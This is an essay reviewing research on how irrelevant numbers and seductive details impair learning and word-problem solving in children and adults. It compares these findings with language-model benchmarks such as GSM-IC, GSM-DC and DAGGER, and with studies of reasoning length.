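Ng's results make poor identification of relevant information the stronger explanation for why pupils use irrelevant numbers, but this explanation may be circular. *Development of Children's Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (Jiménez and Verschaffel, 2014) used a problem that asks how many crayons Lorena has after she buys 12 crayons and a friend gives her a box of 3 pens and 9 crayons. A pupil who knows that the answer is 12 + 9 already knows that the pens are irrelevant, so good identification may just be a sign that the pupil has understood the problem.

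Researchers could avoid this circular reasoning by asking pupils to cross out the numbers they don't need and then solve the same problem. If many pupils crossed out the $6 and still added it, the relevance explanation would fail, and the inhibition explanation would again look likely. The 1999 study came close to this test, but the children underlined parts of one set of problems and solved another.

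Jiménez and Verschaffel describe an experiment by Littlefield and Rieser in which fifth graders found irrelevant facts harder to reject when they resembled the relevant ones. In one problem with less similar information, Anthony runs 12 miles and then 9 miles in a race while Shelley sells 15 quarts of lemonade, and the question is how far Anthony ran. Mathematically successful pupils were right about 95% of the time and less successful ones about 65%.

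This helps answer a question that Ng's comparison of numbers and words left open. A delivery charge is probably a more harmful distractor than a shoe size because, like the refund, it is an amount of money. A simple failure to suppress numbers wouldn't predict this difference unless similar numbers were also harder to suppress. Difficulty identifying which facts are relevant predicts it directly, because similar facts are harder to tell apart.

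### The belief that every number counts

A pupil may be able to judge relevance but see no reason to try. Jiménez and Verschaffel argue that pupils come to believe, without being told, that the answer to a word problem must use all its numbers. They interviewed 300 Spanish pupils individually, 50 from each of grades 1 to 6, and asked them to explain their answers. On the problem about Lorena's crayons, 57.3% of the pupils were right. Of the wrong answers, 82.7% came from adding all three numbers, a mistake made by about 35% of all the pupils.

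Textbooks give pupils good reason for this belief. Jiménez and Verschaffel cite an analysis of addition problems in textbooks from three leading Spanish publishers, which found that only 3.1%, 1.6% and 0.6% of the problems had missing or superfluous information. Always using every number would almost never lead a pupil to a wrong answer on these problems.

In another of their problems, a shepherd has 17 sheep and buys 8 goats, and pupils are asked how many sheep he has. Only 45.7% of the pupils answered 17, and most of the others added the goats. Jiménez and Verschaffel count this as a separate type of problem, but the goats are irrelevant information in the sense used here. This problem may be harder than the crayon problem because a pupil who ignores the goats has nothing left to calculate, which contradicts a second belief, that every problem requires a calculation.

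Selter gave third graders a version of the "captain's age" question that does have an answer, in which a shepherd is 27 years old and has 19 sheep and 10 goats. Half the children still calculated with the three numbers when asked how old the shepherd was.

It is less clear that school teaches this belief. If it did, children should make the error more often the longer they attend. In research cited by Jiménez and Verschaffel, Radatz found that about 10% of kindergartners tried to work out an answer to unanswerable questions like the original one about the captain, compared with 60% of fourth graders. But Baruk found that the share of children who gave an age fell from 88% in grades 1 and 2 to 38% in grades 3 and 4. In the Spanish study, success on the problem about crayons rose from 34% in first grade to 82% in sixth. Older pupils may hold the belief just as firmly but understand the story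 well enough to overrule it, or the belief may weaken with age.

Jiménez and Verschaffel acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they inferred the belief from children's answers and did not ask about it. Muth got closer to students' reasoning by having them think aloud as they worked, and found that they held several misconceptions about how to solve word problems. A direct test would be to tell pupils beforehand that some of the numbers are not needed. If the belief causes the errors, pupils who understand the story should immediately make fewer of them. If they still use the irrelevant numbers, the errors must have another cause.

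### Adults who calculate without needing to

Adults make this kind of error too. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) asked 102 people how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box that is 3 feet deep, wide and long. Only 26% gave the correct answer, zero, while 54% answered 27.

In one of the main experiments, people were more likely to do an unnecessary sum when it was harder. They read that Joey bought a pack of chips, saw the prices of water, chips and gum, and were asked how much he spent. When the prices were $3, $1 and $2, 23% of people gave the total for all three products. When the prices were $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70, 37% did.

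People use irrelevant numbers more often when the numbers are harder to work with. Lawson and colleagues suggest that simple but not trivial arithmetic draws attention away from working out what the question asks. A belief that every number counts doesn't predict this difference, because it applies equally to easy and hard numbers. People with better scores on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking made the error less often, but harder numbers affected them no less than they affected other people. Limited attention may therefore contribute to the error even if inhibition, as psychologists usually measure it, does not.

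Another, more charitable explanation is that people read word problems as they would ordinary conversation, in which they expect a speaker to mention only what matters. The philosopher Paul Grice made this expectation part of his theory of conversation. If a friend asked you what refund she was owed and mentioned a $6 delivery charge, you would assume the charge was relevant, and you would usually be right. On this account, someone who uses an irrelevant number is reading sensibly, and the writer of the problem has broken the rules of conversation.

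Boguraev and colleagues make a related argument about mathematics. Writing 3x + 9 instead of 3(x + 3) conveys something to a reader although the two are equal, and even logically extraneous information can affect how people interpret an expression. Children's explanations of their answers about the captain also fit this account. In one explanation that Selter collected, the captain had bought an animal for each year of his life. Children who say this may be assuming that the question makes sense and supplying the missing connection, or they may have invented the story afterwards to defend their answer.

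Lawson and colleagues tested part of the conversational account by having 602 people choose the three prices from lists before seeing the question about Joey, so that they could not assume the experimenter had picked those particular prices for a reason. Still, 53% of those who chose from round prices added all three, as did 68% of those who chose from awkward ones.

This rules out only a narrow version of the account. The experimenters still wrote a question that mentioned three products, and asking people to choose three prices may have suggested that all three would be needed. A better test would be to tell people that a computer had inserted a random fact into each problem. People wouldn't expect a random fact to be relevant, so if they use irrelevant numbers because they trust the writer, they should mostly stop.

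### What would help?

Someone who recognises an irrelevant number but can't suppress it will gain little from an instruction to ignore it. Shortening the text or removing the number would help more.

A general warning should also do little for someone who can't tell which numbers matter, because it doesn't identify the ones to ignore. That person needs someone to mark the relevant facts or give lessons in finding them.

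For pupils who assume that every number is relevant, Jiménez and Verschaffel recommend regular practice with problems that have superfluous, misleading or missing data. They also want teachers to openly discuss the unwritten rules of word problems. A warning might be enough for pupils who can already judge relevance, and for adults who trust the writer to mention only what matters.

One way to counter direct translation is to make pupils think about the story before they can calculate. In *Removing opportunities to calculate improves students' performance on subsequent word problems*, Givvin, Moroz and colleagues had students write explanations of three problems. Half the students saw the problems with the numbers removed, and they did better on similar problems afterwards than the other half.

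A warning could also help researchers tell these explanations apart. It should help much more if people expected every number to matter than if they can't identify the irrelevant one or can't suppress it. Removing the irrelevant number should help whatever the cause, so researchers would learn little from its success about why people used the number.

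## How strong is the seductive-details effect?

On average, interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson slightly lower students' scores. In the newest pooled estimate, the average student who gets them scores at about the 44th percentile of students who don't. Earlier estimates of the harm were two or three times as large, though many individual experiments found none. The research on lessons is still useful alongside the research on word problems, because psychologists have tested how irrelevant material causes harm more thoroughly in lessons than in word problems.

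### The standard experiment

Garner, Gillingham and White (1989), in *Effects of 'Seductive Details' on Macroprocessing and Microprocessing in Adults and Children*, gave 20 adults three paragraphs about differences among insects. Half read a version with extra statements that were interesting but unimportant. Everyone then wrote down the important information. Readers without the details probably recalled 93% of the main ideas, compared with 43% for readers with them. Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, report these figures as the percentages of readers who listed all the main ideas, but with ten readers in each group, such percentages would have to be multiples of ten. Each group could recall 30 main ideas in total, three per reader, and 28 and 13 out of 30 come to 93% and 43%.

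The adults did not rate the text as more interesting when it included the details. The details also did not affect a second task, in which the adults matched pictures of animals using differences mentioned in the text.

Later experiments usually added a *transfer test*, which asks people to apply what they have learned to new questions. Many used a lesson by Harp and Mayer that explains how lightning forms through a chain of causes: warm, moist air rises and condenses into a cloud, water and ice moving inside the cloud separate electrical charges, and the charges then rush between cloud and ground. The seductive details, such as a photograph of a beach with a caption calling swimmers "sitting ducks", are about what lightning does when it strikes. They are on topic but don't help explain how lightning forms.

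In *Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning* (2001), Mayer, Heiser and Lonn showed 78 college students a narrated animation of this lesson. Some heard six extra sentences of seductive details. Students then explained how lightning works and answered transfer questions, such as why there might be clouds but no lightning. Those who heard the details recalled 3.76 of eight key ideas, compared with 5.07 for the others, and gave 3.05 acceptable transfer answers, compared with 3.95.

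### Three possible mechanisms

In 1998 Harp and Mayer distinguished three ways in which seductive details might impair learning. The details could draw attention away from the important material (*distraction*), interrupt the chain of ideas so that the learner fails to connect one step to the next (*disruption*), or activate the wrong prior knowledge, around which the learner then organises the lesson (*diversion*). For example, a student who starts a lesson on how lightning forms with stories of people struck by it might think the lesson is about danger, and interpret the rising air and ice crystals in that light.

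Changing where the details appear in a lesson helps to tell these explanations apart. Details can interrupt a chain of ideas only if they come in the middle of it. If they activate the wrong knowledge, they should harm learning when they come at the start, before the learner has a framework for the lesson, but not at the end. Harp and Mayer found that early details harmed learning and late ones didn't.

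Mayer and colleagues ran a cleaner version with 32 students, showing six short video clips about lightning storms either all before or all after the animation so that the clips never interrupted the explanation. Students who saw the clips first averaged 2.94 acceptable transfer answers, and those who saw them last averaged 4.38. In the team's previous experiment, other students had averaged 4.43 with no clips and 3.41 with clips scattered through the lesson. Clips at the end therefore seem not to have hurt transfer. The result also counts against the idea that an entertaining opening makes students pay more attention to what follows.

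This is weak evidence for diversion because each group had only 16 students. The students who saw the clips last also reported knowing somewhat more about weather beforehand, though not significantly, and the two groups did not differ reliably in recall. Later experiments on placement have produced conflicting results, as González, Saux and Burin (2019) note in *The decorative images' seductive effect in e-learning depends on attentional inhibition*.

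Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023), in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, tested the mechanisms by varying instructions instead of placement. Their 248 participants had six and a half minutes to study the lightning lesson online. Those who saw the details without any instruction about them recalled an average of 1.77 of nine ideas, against 2.56 for those who didn't see the details. Telling people that the details were irrelevant removed most of this loss. Telling them to treat the details as a separate topic, which should prevent disruption, raised recall only to 2.09, not significantly better than no instruction. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from diversion rather than disruption.

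The evidence supports diversion more strongly than it rules out disruption. People who thought the details were relevant reported spending more of their time on them, and recalled less. But people told to keep the topics separate said they had spent 33% of their time on the details, compared with 22% for those given no instruction. The extra time could have cancelled out any benefit from less disruption. The comparison also had little statistical power.

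### A shrinking estimate

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tests, it first puts their results on a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

g = c × (mean with details − mean without details) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and c is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. Without the correction, the measure is called Cohen's d. A negative value means that the details lowered scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a g of −0.16 is a loss of 2.4 points.

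Rey's 2012 meta-analysis of 39 studies found that seductive details reduced recall by 0.30 standard deviations and transfer by 0.48. Sundararajan and Adesope (2020), in *Keep it Coherent*, pooled 68 effects from 58 papers with 7,521 participants. The effect was g = −0.41 in studies that measured both recall and transfer, and g = −0.37 in studies that measured only recall. Six results from studies that measured only transfer were in the opposite direction, but not significantly.

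Cheng Chao, Wang Zhe and their colleagues published the latest meta-analysis in 2026. It covered 50 experiments and 20,683 students and found an overall effect of g = −0.16, according to East China Normal University's *Associate Professor Wang Zhe and PhD Student Cheng Chao Publish High-Impact Research* (2026). The conference summary, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, reports 177 separate effects.

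If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, g can be converted to two more familiar measures, a percentile and an overlap. The percentile below is where the average student who saw the details would rank among students who did not. The overlap is the area the two curves share.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Effect | Percentile | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rey | Recall | −0.30 | 38th | 88% |
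| Rey | Transfer | −0.48 | 32nd | 81% |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | Studies measuring both | −0.41 | 34th | 84% |
| Cheng, Wang and colleagues | All outcomes | −0.16 | 44th | 94% |

A g of −0.16 means that if you picked one student at random from each group, the one who wasn't given the seductive details would score higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the details had no effect.

The three analyses pooled different sets of studies, and the latest used a three-level model, which allows for the fact that several effects from one study are not independent, so the smaller number doesn't mean that students have become harder to distract. Tislar and Steelman also say that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, may have inflated estimates. Cheng and Wang's group found that the effect varied with sample size. If the smaller studies gave larger effects,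 that would be consistent with publication bias, because a small study usually needs a large effect to reach significance. The −0.16 is the best single figure available, but it averages over very different conditions.

### What changes the size of the effect

The effect varied greatly with the kind of detail in Rey's analysis. Irrelevant illustrations lowered recall by 0.95 standard deviations and transfer by 0.83. Irrelevant text, which is closer to a distractor in a word problem, lowered recall by 0.27 and transfer by 0.65. The effect was also stronger when learners had limited time.

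According to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning*, the 2020 analysis found greater harm when a detail stood next to an informative diagram or stayed on the screen throughout. The harm was also greater on paper than in digital lessons, and greater in some subjects, including the natural sciences, than in others. The 2026 analysis found that the harm also varied with the language of the material and the learning environment. It found the most harm to comprehension, then to recall, and the least to transfer. Rey had found more harm to transfer than to recall, so it is still unclear which kind of learning suffers most.

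Cheng and Wang's group also tested why the details harm learning. Cognitive load theory distinguishes three demands on our limited working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, germane load from the effort of learning it, and *extraneous cognitive load* from features of the lesson that don't help anyone learn. In the pooled data, details raised extraneous load, and higher extraneous load was associated with worse learning. The other two kinds of load did not explain the harm.

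This supports the theory, but not conclusively. The load a learner feels isn't randomly assigned, as the details are, so a student who is struggling for some other reason may both score badly and report high load. Individual experiments also disagree. In the study by Kienitz and colleagues, details raised ratings of extraneous load, but the ratings did not significantly predict recall or transfer.

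The finding also doesn't show which of the three mechanisms is responsible, since distraction, disruption and diversion could all add to extraneous load. Kienitz and colleagues measured that load partly with the statement "it was difficult to recognize the most important information". This nearly describes poor relevance identification, which was associated with a larger loss from irrelevant numbers in Ng's experiments. Researchers who study lessons and those who study word problems may be describing the same difficulty under different names.

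### Length, interest and difficulty

In most of these experiments, the lesson with details was also longer. The details made Garner's passage almost 40% longer, so its readers may have missed main ideas just because they had more to read. Interesting details also tend to need longer sentences, which may be harder to read. Some researchers added details to material that was already interesting, or did not explain how they had rated interest and importance.

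Tislar and Steelman tried to remove these problems in an experiment with 132 undergraduates. They wrote a 987-word lesson on plate tectonics and had 55 people rate possible additions for interest and importance. They then added 464 words of interesting details to one version and 458 words of dull details at the same reading level to another, and left a third unchanged. Half the students also received a list of learning objectives.

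The interesting details lowered scores only when students had the objectives, even though the objectives should have protected students by showing them what mattered. With objectives, students scored 8.78 out of 10 on the core content when the details were interesting, 9.60 when they were dull and 9.44 when there were none. Transfer scores followed a similar pattern (3.36, 4.08 and 4.11 out of 5). Without objectives, the interesting details made no significant difference to either test, and students with dull details did better on transfer than students with none.

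Tislar and Steelman considered whether keeping the objectives in mind had overloaded the students, but ratings of mental effort did not differ between the groups. The result could well be due to chance. Excluding students who had studied geology left only 16 to 22 in each group, and scores on the core test were so high that they left little room for differences. Harp and Mayer had found that objectives raised scores without reducing the effect of seductive details. The puzzling finding about objectives therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Dull details of the same length did no harm in either condition, which is a more useful result because it shows that length alone can't explain the effect where it did appear.

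### When details do no harm, or help

Of the 39 studies in Rey's analysis, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. A 2019 special issue of *Applied Cognitive Psychology* was also divided. Of its 11 papers, five supported the effect, two found a benefit from seductive details, two found no support and two did not test the effect directly. One of the papers that did not support the effect used Harp and Mayer's own lightning material.

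Weak distractors may explain some null results. Rey (2012), in *How seductive are decorative elements in learning material?*, varied the amount of decoration around a text and in a flow chart and found no significant effect on recall or transfer among 95 students. But in *Testing the seductive details effect* (Wang, Ardasheva and colleagues, 2021), students who read the longer of two sets of seductive text did better on transfer than those who read the shorter set or none. If details only took up time and attention, more of them should have done more harm.

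One explanation for such benefits is the learner's state of mind. *The Paradox of Seduction by Irrelevant Details* followed trainees through a real course in which some modules contained jokes, stories or clips. The details helped learning by reducing negative feelings, but they also hurt it by leading trainees to review the material faster and spend less time on it. They interfered with the attention of trainees who knew little about the subject and improved the attention of those who already knew a lot. Short laboratory lessons can easily miss the emotional benefit because learners have little time to get bored. Most sessions in the 2020 analysis lasted six to 12 minutes.

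When González and colleagues had 126 students read texts online at home, decorative pictures lowered comprehension from 9.54 to 9.24 out of 12, a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is close to the 2026 average. In a second study, with 61 students and harder texts, the pictures harmed students who were poor at ignoring irrelevant things. That ability, called inhibition, therefore seems to matter here, although Ng found no link between it and the harm from irrelevant numbers. The findings may differ because a colourful picture is harder to ignore than a number in a sentence.

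### Learning from a text and working with it

These experiments measure what people remember or understand after a lesson has ended. A student might forget why a cloud's top freezes because she was thinking about swimmers. Someone solving a word problem can avoid this kind of forgetting by rereading the problem, and an agent refunding Nora's lamp can avoid it because the order table is still in its context.

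Diversion could still affect word problems, because it happens during reading. A solver who has taken Nora's question to be about everything she paid may reread the delivery charge and find that it fits that interpretation. Distraction could also affect them if time is short. But seductive details are chosen because they are interesting, and a $6 delivery charge is not, so the −0.16 can't be used to predict how much accuracy drops on word problems, even for people.

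An open-book version of the lightning experiment would help separate these possibilities. Half the students would keep the lesson, with or without the details, in front of them during the test. If the details no longer lowered these students' scores, the harm would have come mainly from effects on memory. If the scores were still lower, the details would have affected how students understood or searched the text, and the comparison with word problems would be much closer.

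## Do language models make the same errors on word problems?

Language models make some of the same errors as schoolchildren. Their accuracy tends to fall most when distractors resemble the needed facts, and a high score on problems without distractors doesn't guarantee a small drop when distractors are added. But adding more distractors can keep lowering a model's accuracy, and some models do worse the longer they reason. The simplest tests are also now too easy for leading models, so results from a few years ago don't show how current models perform.

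### The first tests

In 2023, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called GSM-IC, in which each problem is one of 100 grade-school problems with one irrelevant sentence added. They tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, on a sample of 4,000 of these problems. They varied the text before each problem (the prompt) to include a worked example in ordinary steps, an example split into subproblems, an example solved with a short Python program, or no example. The table gives the results for Codex, in percent.

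| Prompt | Clean | With distractor | Drop | Solved under every distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 95.0 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| Subproblems | 94.0 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 5.0 |
| No example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 |

The last column counts an original problem as solved only if the model got every version of it right, and each problem had about 40 versions in the sample. If errors were random, a model that was right 72.4% of the time would almost never get all 40 right, so the errors must have clustered on some problems. The measure is also strict, because with random errors even a model that was right 99% of the time would solve only about two-thirds of the problems. Still, it is useful as a warning that a model that ignores one distractor may be misled by another.

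The measured drops in accuracy may be somewhat too large, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of the prompts had already solved. When the prompt included an example solved in ordinary steps, Codex got 95% of these problems right but only 60% of a wider set. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, and any change to the text might have made them wrong. Comparing one kind of distractor with another avoids this problem, because every version has an added sentence.

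The topic of that sentence mattered most. With the three prompts that included an example, Codex scored 13 to 19 points lower when the sentence was on topic than when it was off topic. It scored 1 to 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the story than when it mentioned a stranger. Whether the number in the sentence was similar in size to those in the problem changed the score by at most 4 points. Similarly, Littlefield and Rieser found that fifth graders had more trouble rejecting irrelevant facts that resembled the relevant ones.

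Some errors did not involve using the distractor. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence mentions things her neighbour buys every 10 months. With the subproblem prompt, the model used the 10 in its calculation and got $960. With the ordinary prompt, it repeated the added sentence but did not use the 10, and multiplied $8 by 12 to get $96. Both errors appeared only after the sentence was added, but distractor uptake counts only the first.

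A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of problems that also contain conditions with no effect on the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues report in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) that accuracy fell significantly on these problems in models of very different sizes. They also argue that many distractors in earlier tests, including GSM-IC, are too easy to spot. A solver who learns that sentences about shoe sizes never matter can skip them without understanding the problem.

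Their own method has a language model write a distractor, check it and rewrite it until it fits the story. In one of the resulting problems, Albert buys large pizzas with 16 slices and small ones with 8, and the text adds that a medium pizza has 12. This is a fair test of whether a solver can select the relevant information. But in the example they give the model to imitate, five friends share a restaurant bill, and a $5 service fee applies to totals above $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee is irrelevant, but a solver has to add up the bill to know this. The solver is therefore right to consider the fee, and an error may come from the addition rather than from distraction.

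### Newer models and old scores

By 2025, ordinary word problems were no longer hard for leading models. Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 213 standard problems, five times each. One of the models, o3, got every problem right every time. It is a *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models also kept high accuracy on GSM-IC, even when they reasoned for longer.

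The scores of Codex and GPT-3.5 are therefore only of historical interest. Most of the scores that follow are also becoming outdated, because they come from small open models or from leading models no newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Companies have released much stronger models since. The way errors change with the kind and number of distractors is more likely to carry over to those models than any particular percentage.

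### Does the first distractor do most of the harm?

In Ng's experiment, one irrelevant number hurt 11-year-olds' performance as much as three did. The most systematic test of how the number of distractors affects models is GSM-DC, the benchmark in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* It varies the number of distractors from 1 to 15 and the number of solution steps from 2 to 5. To generate each problem, a program builds a network of quantities that depend on one another, marks the path to the answer, adds quantities that lie off the path, and turns the network into sentences.

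In an easy example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The answer is 4, and the sentence about the Engineering Campus is a distractor.

The researchers gave six models 100 problems in each condition. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

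These scores understate how often the models reached the correct final answer. A solution passed only if every line of the working was correct and it contained no unneeded quantity. A model that calculated an extra number and then ignored it therefore failed, although a teacher would probably have marked its solution correct. The proportion of correct final answers also fell as distractors were added, but it stayed relatively high. The benchmark also uses unusual arithmetic. To keep the numbers small, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by five, so 4 × 4 equals 1.

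The researchers summarise the results with a power law. If m is the number of distractors and E is the share of solutions that fail, then

E(m) ∝ m^δ.

The larger δ is, the faster errors grow with the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the researchers report that δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step problems, and conclude that distractors do more harm when the reasoning is longer. In this, the model would differ from Hickendorff's Dutch pupils, for whom distractors did about as much harm on one-step problems as on two-step ones.

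But the second exponent doesn't fit the scores. With δ = 0.49, going from 1 to 15 distractors would multiply the failures by 15^0.49, or about 3.8. Grok-3-Beta already failed 57% of the five-step problems with one distractor, so its failure rate with fifteen would be over 200%. The actual rate rose to 81%, which gives δ ≈ 0.13, barely higher than for two-step problems. Distractors may still add more percentage points of failure on harder problems, because the same proportional growth starts from a higher failure rate, but the reported exponents aren't good evidence for this.

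With δ = 0.13, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy would fall from 43% with one distractor to about 34% with three and 19% with fifteen. Each extra distractor would reduce accuracy by less than the one before. The curve has no point for zero distractors, so it can't show how much the first one reduces accuracy.

Results on problems with diagrams are closer to Ng's. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models that take images as well as text, with one to four irrelevant figures placed around the diagram of a mathematics problem. The first figure lowered accuracy, and further figures made much less difference. However, when the models had to classify the main object in a photograph, accuracy kept falling as the number of irrelevant objects grew.

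Extra distractors can even help. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that look like famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models tended to recognise the birthday paradox and attempt its complicated solution. When they controlled how long the models reasoned, Gema and colleagues found that adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. The researchers suggest that the extra sentences made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the models were more likely to answer the actual question.

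Ng's result therefore holds for models only in some tasks. It is also unclear whether people would do better than models with fifteen distractors, because Ng tested no more than three.

### Similar facts are the hardest to ignore

The evidence on kinds of distractor is more consistent. *DAGGER* started from 1,250 mathematics problems in Bangla and made three versions of each, every one with a different kind of distractor. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers had not changed, which left 3,685 problems with an average of 2.7 distractors each. The table illustrates the three kinds with Nora's lamps and gives the range of error rates across models.

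| Kind of distractor | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of object, different owner or place | Nora's neighbour bought three lamps. | 46–94% |
| Another property of the same object | Each lamp weighs 2 kilograms. | 24–81% |
| An event with no effect | Nora ordered a third lamp but cancelled it. | 27–86% |

These rates include problems that the models would have got wrong anyway, but the rows can still be compared because nearly every original problem appears with all three kinds of distractor. Quantities that belonged to somebody else caused the most errors, probably because ruling them out requires keeping track of who owns what. An unneeded weight is easier to rule out when the question is about money.

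Standard models lost up to 41 percentage points. The largest drop was in a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one of the two problem sets, losing three quarters of its accuracy on the clean problems. Two small reasoning models from the Qwen 3 family were more robust. They lost 14 to 20 points, or between a sixth and a quarter of their accuracy on the clean problems, but used about five times as many tokens as the standard models.

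A small drop can also be a sign of weakness, as with Hickendorff's third graders. One standard model lost only 3.2 points on one problem set, but it had solved just 26.4% of the clean problems, so its score had little room to fall.

Distractors can lower accuracy by being unexpected as well as by resembling the needed information. Bae and colleagues found that, in diagram problems, unrelated tables lowered accuracy more than extra geometric figures did. They suggest that a table next to a geometry problem was so unusual that it confused the models.

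These experiments don't separate the effects of irrelevant numbers and irrelevant words as cleanly as Ng does, but extra words do seem to hurt some models. Strohmaier and colleagues report that long irrelevant descriptions, in a problem set called E-GSM, lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from around 93% to around 80%. Extra words did little harm to ordinary pupils, but the pupils' texts were short, so this comparison doesn't show whether models are more sensitive to irrelevant words than pupils are.

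### When longer reasoning makes things worse

A distracted person might recover by thinking longer, and Gema and colleagues tested whether models do too. They used very simple questions. A typical one begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The distractors were mathematical statements, such as probabilities, in one set of questions and pieces of Python code in the other.

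The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the models to reason for a set number of tokens, or at a low, medium or high level. In the natural version, they let each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

With little or no reasoning, the models almost always answered the questions with mathematical distractors correctly. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and its accuracy on questions with Python code fell to about 80% in the controlled version. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less, possibly in part because it reasoned more briefly on these questions.

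Only the controlled version can show that longer reasoning causes errors. In the natural version, a model that gets confused on an attempt will probably also write more, so long attempts would be less accurate even if the length did no harm. This may be what happened with DeepSeek R1, whose accuracy fell steeply only in the natural version. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both versions, so the extra reasoning probably caused its errors.

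Lee and colleagues also ranked five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on two of their four benchmarks. With hard negatives, it went with lower accuracy on all four, for every model they tested. The same caution applies, because they didn't set the length of reasoning in this experiment. The hard negatives may have caused both the errors and the extra length.

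Gema and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. The models often pursued an irrelevant detail, considered the simple answer, then returned to the detail and got the question wrong. They also tried to use everything in the prompt. This is sensible when a problem is hard and every clue may matter, but here it gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In the experiments by Bae and colleagues, distractors in the text made the reasoning longer, but distractors in the image lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer. They changed how much of the reasoning was about the wrong objects. A model classified more than 97% of the photographs correctly when less than 20% of the features it described belonged to distractors, and almost none when the share was above 50%.

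The researchers then tested whether these descriptions contributed to the errors. Accuracy rose when they blocked the model from using what it had written about the distractors while it produced the final answer, and fell when they instead blocked what it had written about the target object. The model's written reasoning therefore affected its answer, rather than only justifying one it had already reached.

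Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* They added a true but irrelevant visual detail to the images in 506 questions and compared reasoning models with the standard models they were built from, or with close counterparts. One standard model lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning versions of it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. In a newer family, the standard model lost 1.2 points and the reasoning model 4.0. In the Bangla problems, by contrast, reasoning models held up better, but they belonged to a newer generation than the standard Qwen models, so their better results may not have come from reasoning alone.

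GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 81.6% to 78.1% in the same test. It mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its correct ones. Every model that Sun and colleagues tested mentioned distractors more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, although some questions may have been confusing enough to cause both the mention and the error. Mentioning a distractor is also often harmless, since the standard model in the newer family did so in 35% of its correct answers.

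### The same error, but the same cause?

Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models solve word problems by direct translation. Their main evidence is that the models calculated answers to problems that make no sense. Even o3 did so for 29% of these problems, the way many children do when asked the captain's age.

They also point to training, because the most common collections of word problems for language models consist mainly of standard problems, in which every number is used directly to calculate the answer. In a random sample of 100 problems from SVAMP, a popular collection, nine were nonsensical. An answer key that gives a number for such a problem rewards a model for calculating without checking whether the calculation makes sense. Jiménez and Verschaffel make a very similar point about textbooks, which seem to teach pupils that they should use every number.

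The theory explains blind calculation better than it explains distraction. A solver who could only translate directly could not ignore the irrelevant numbers in GSM-IC, yet reasoning models ignore them most of the time. Some models may have learned GSM-IC's patterns in training, since it has been public since 2023, but that would hardly explain why o3 also stayed fairly steady on the new counting questions. A problem with no sensible answer requires a different skill, because the solver has to reject the question rather than select the relevant facts.

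Boguraev and colleagues offer the more favourable interpretation that models have learned how people communicate mathematics. In one experiment, they had GPT-4o write word problems from equations and then recover the equations from the problems. It recovered the equation in its original order 52% of the time and in the reverse order only 0.2% of the time. The two orders are mathematically equivalent, so the word problems evidently preserved something about how the equation had been written. In another experiment, four smaller models preferred the natural order of steps in nine out of ten mathematical rules and proofs.

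If models have picked up such habits, they may also have learned that people rarely mention a fact for no reason. An on-topic distractor should then mislead them more often than a shoe size, as Shi and colleagues found. Simple number-grabbing doesn't predict this difference, because a shoe size can be added or multiplied as easily as any other number. However, neither experiment by Boguraev and colleagues included distractors, and a model that had trouble identifying relevant facts would also find on-topic distractors harder to rule out. The conventions of human writing are a plausible cause of the errors, but nobody has shown that they are the main one.

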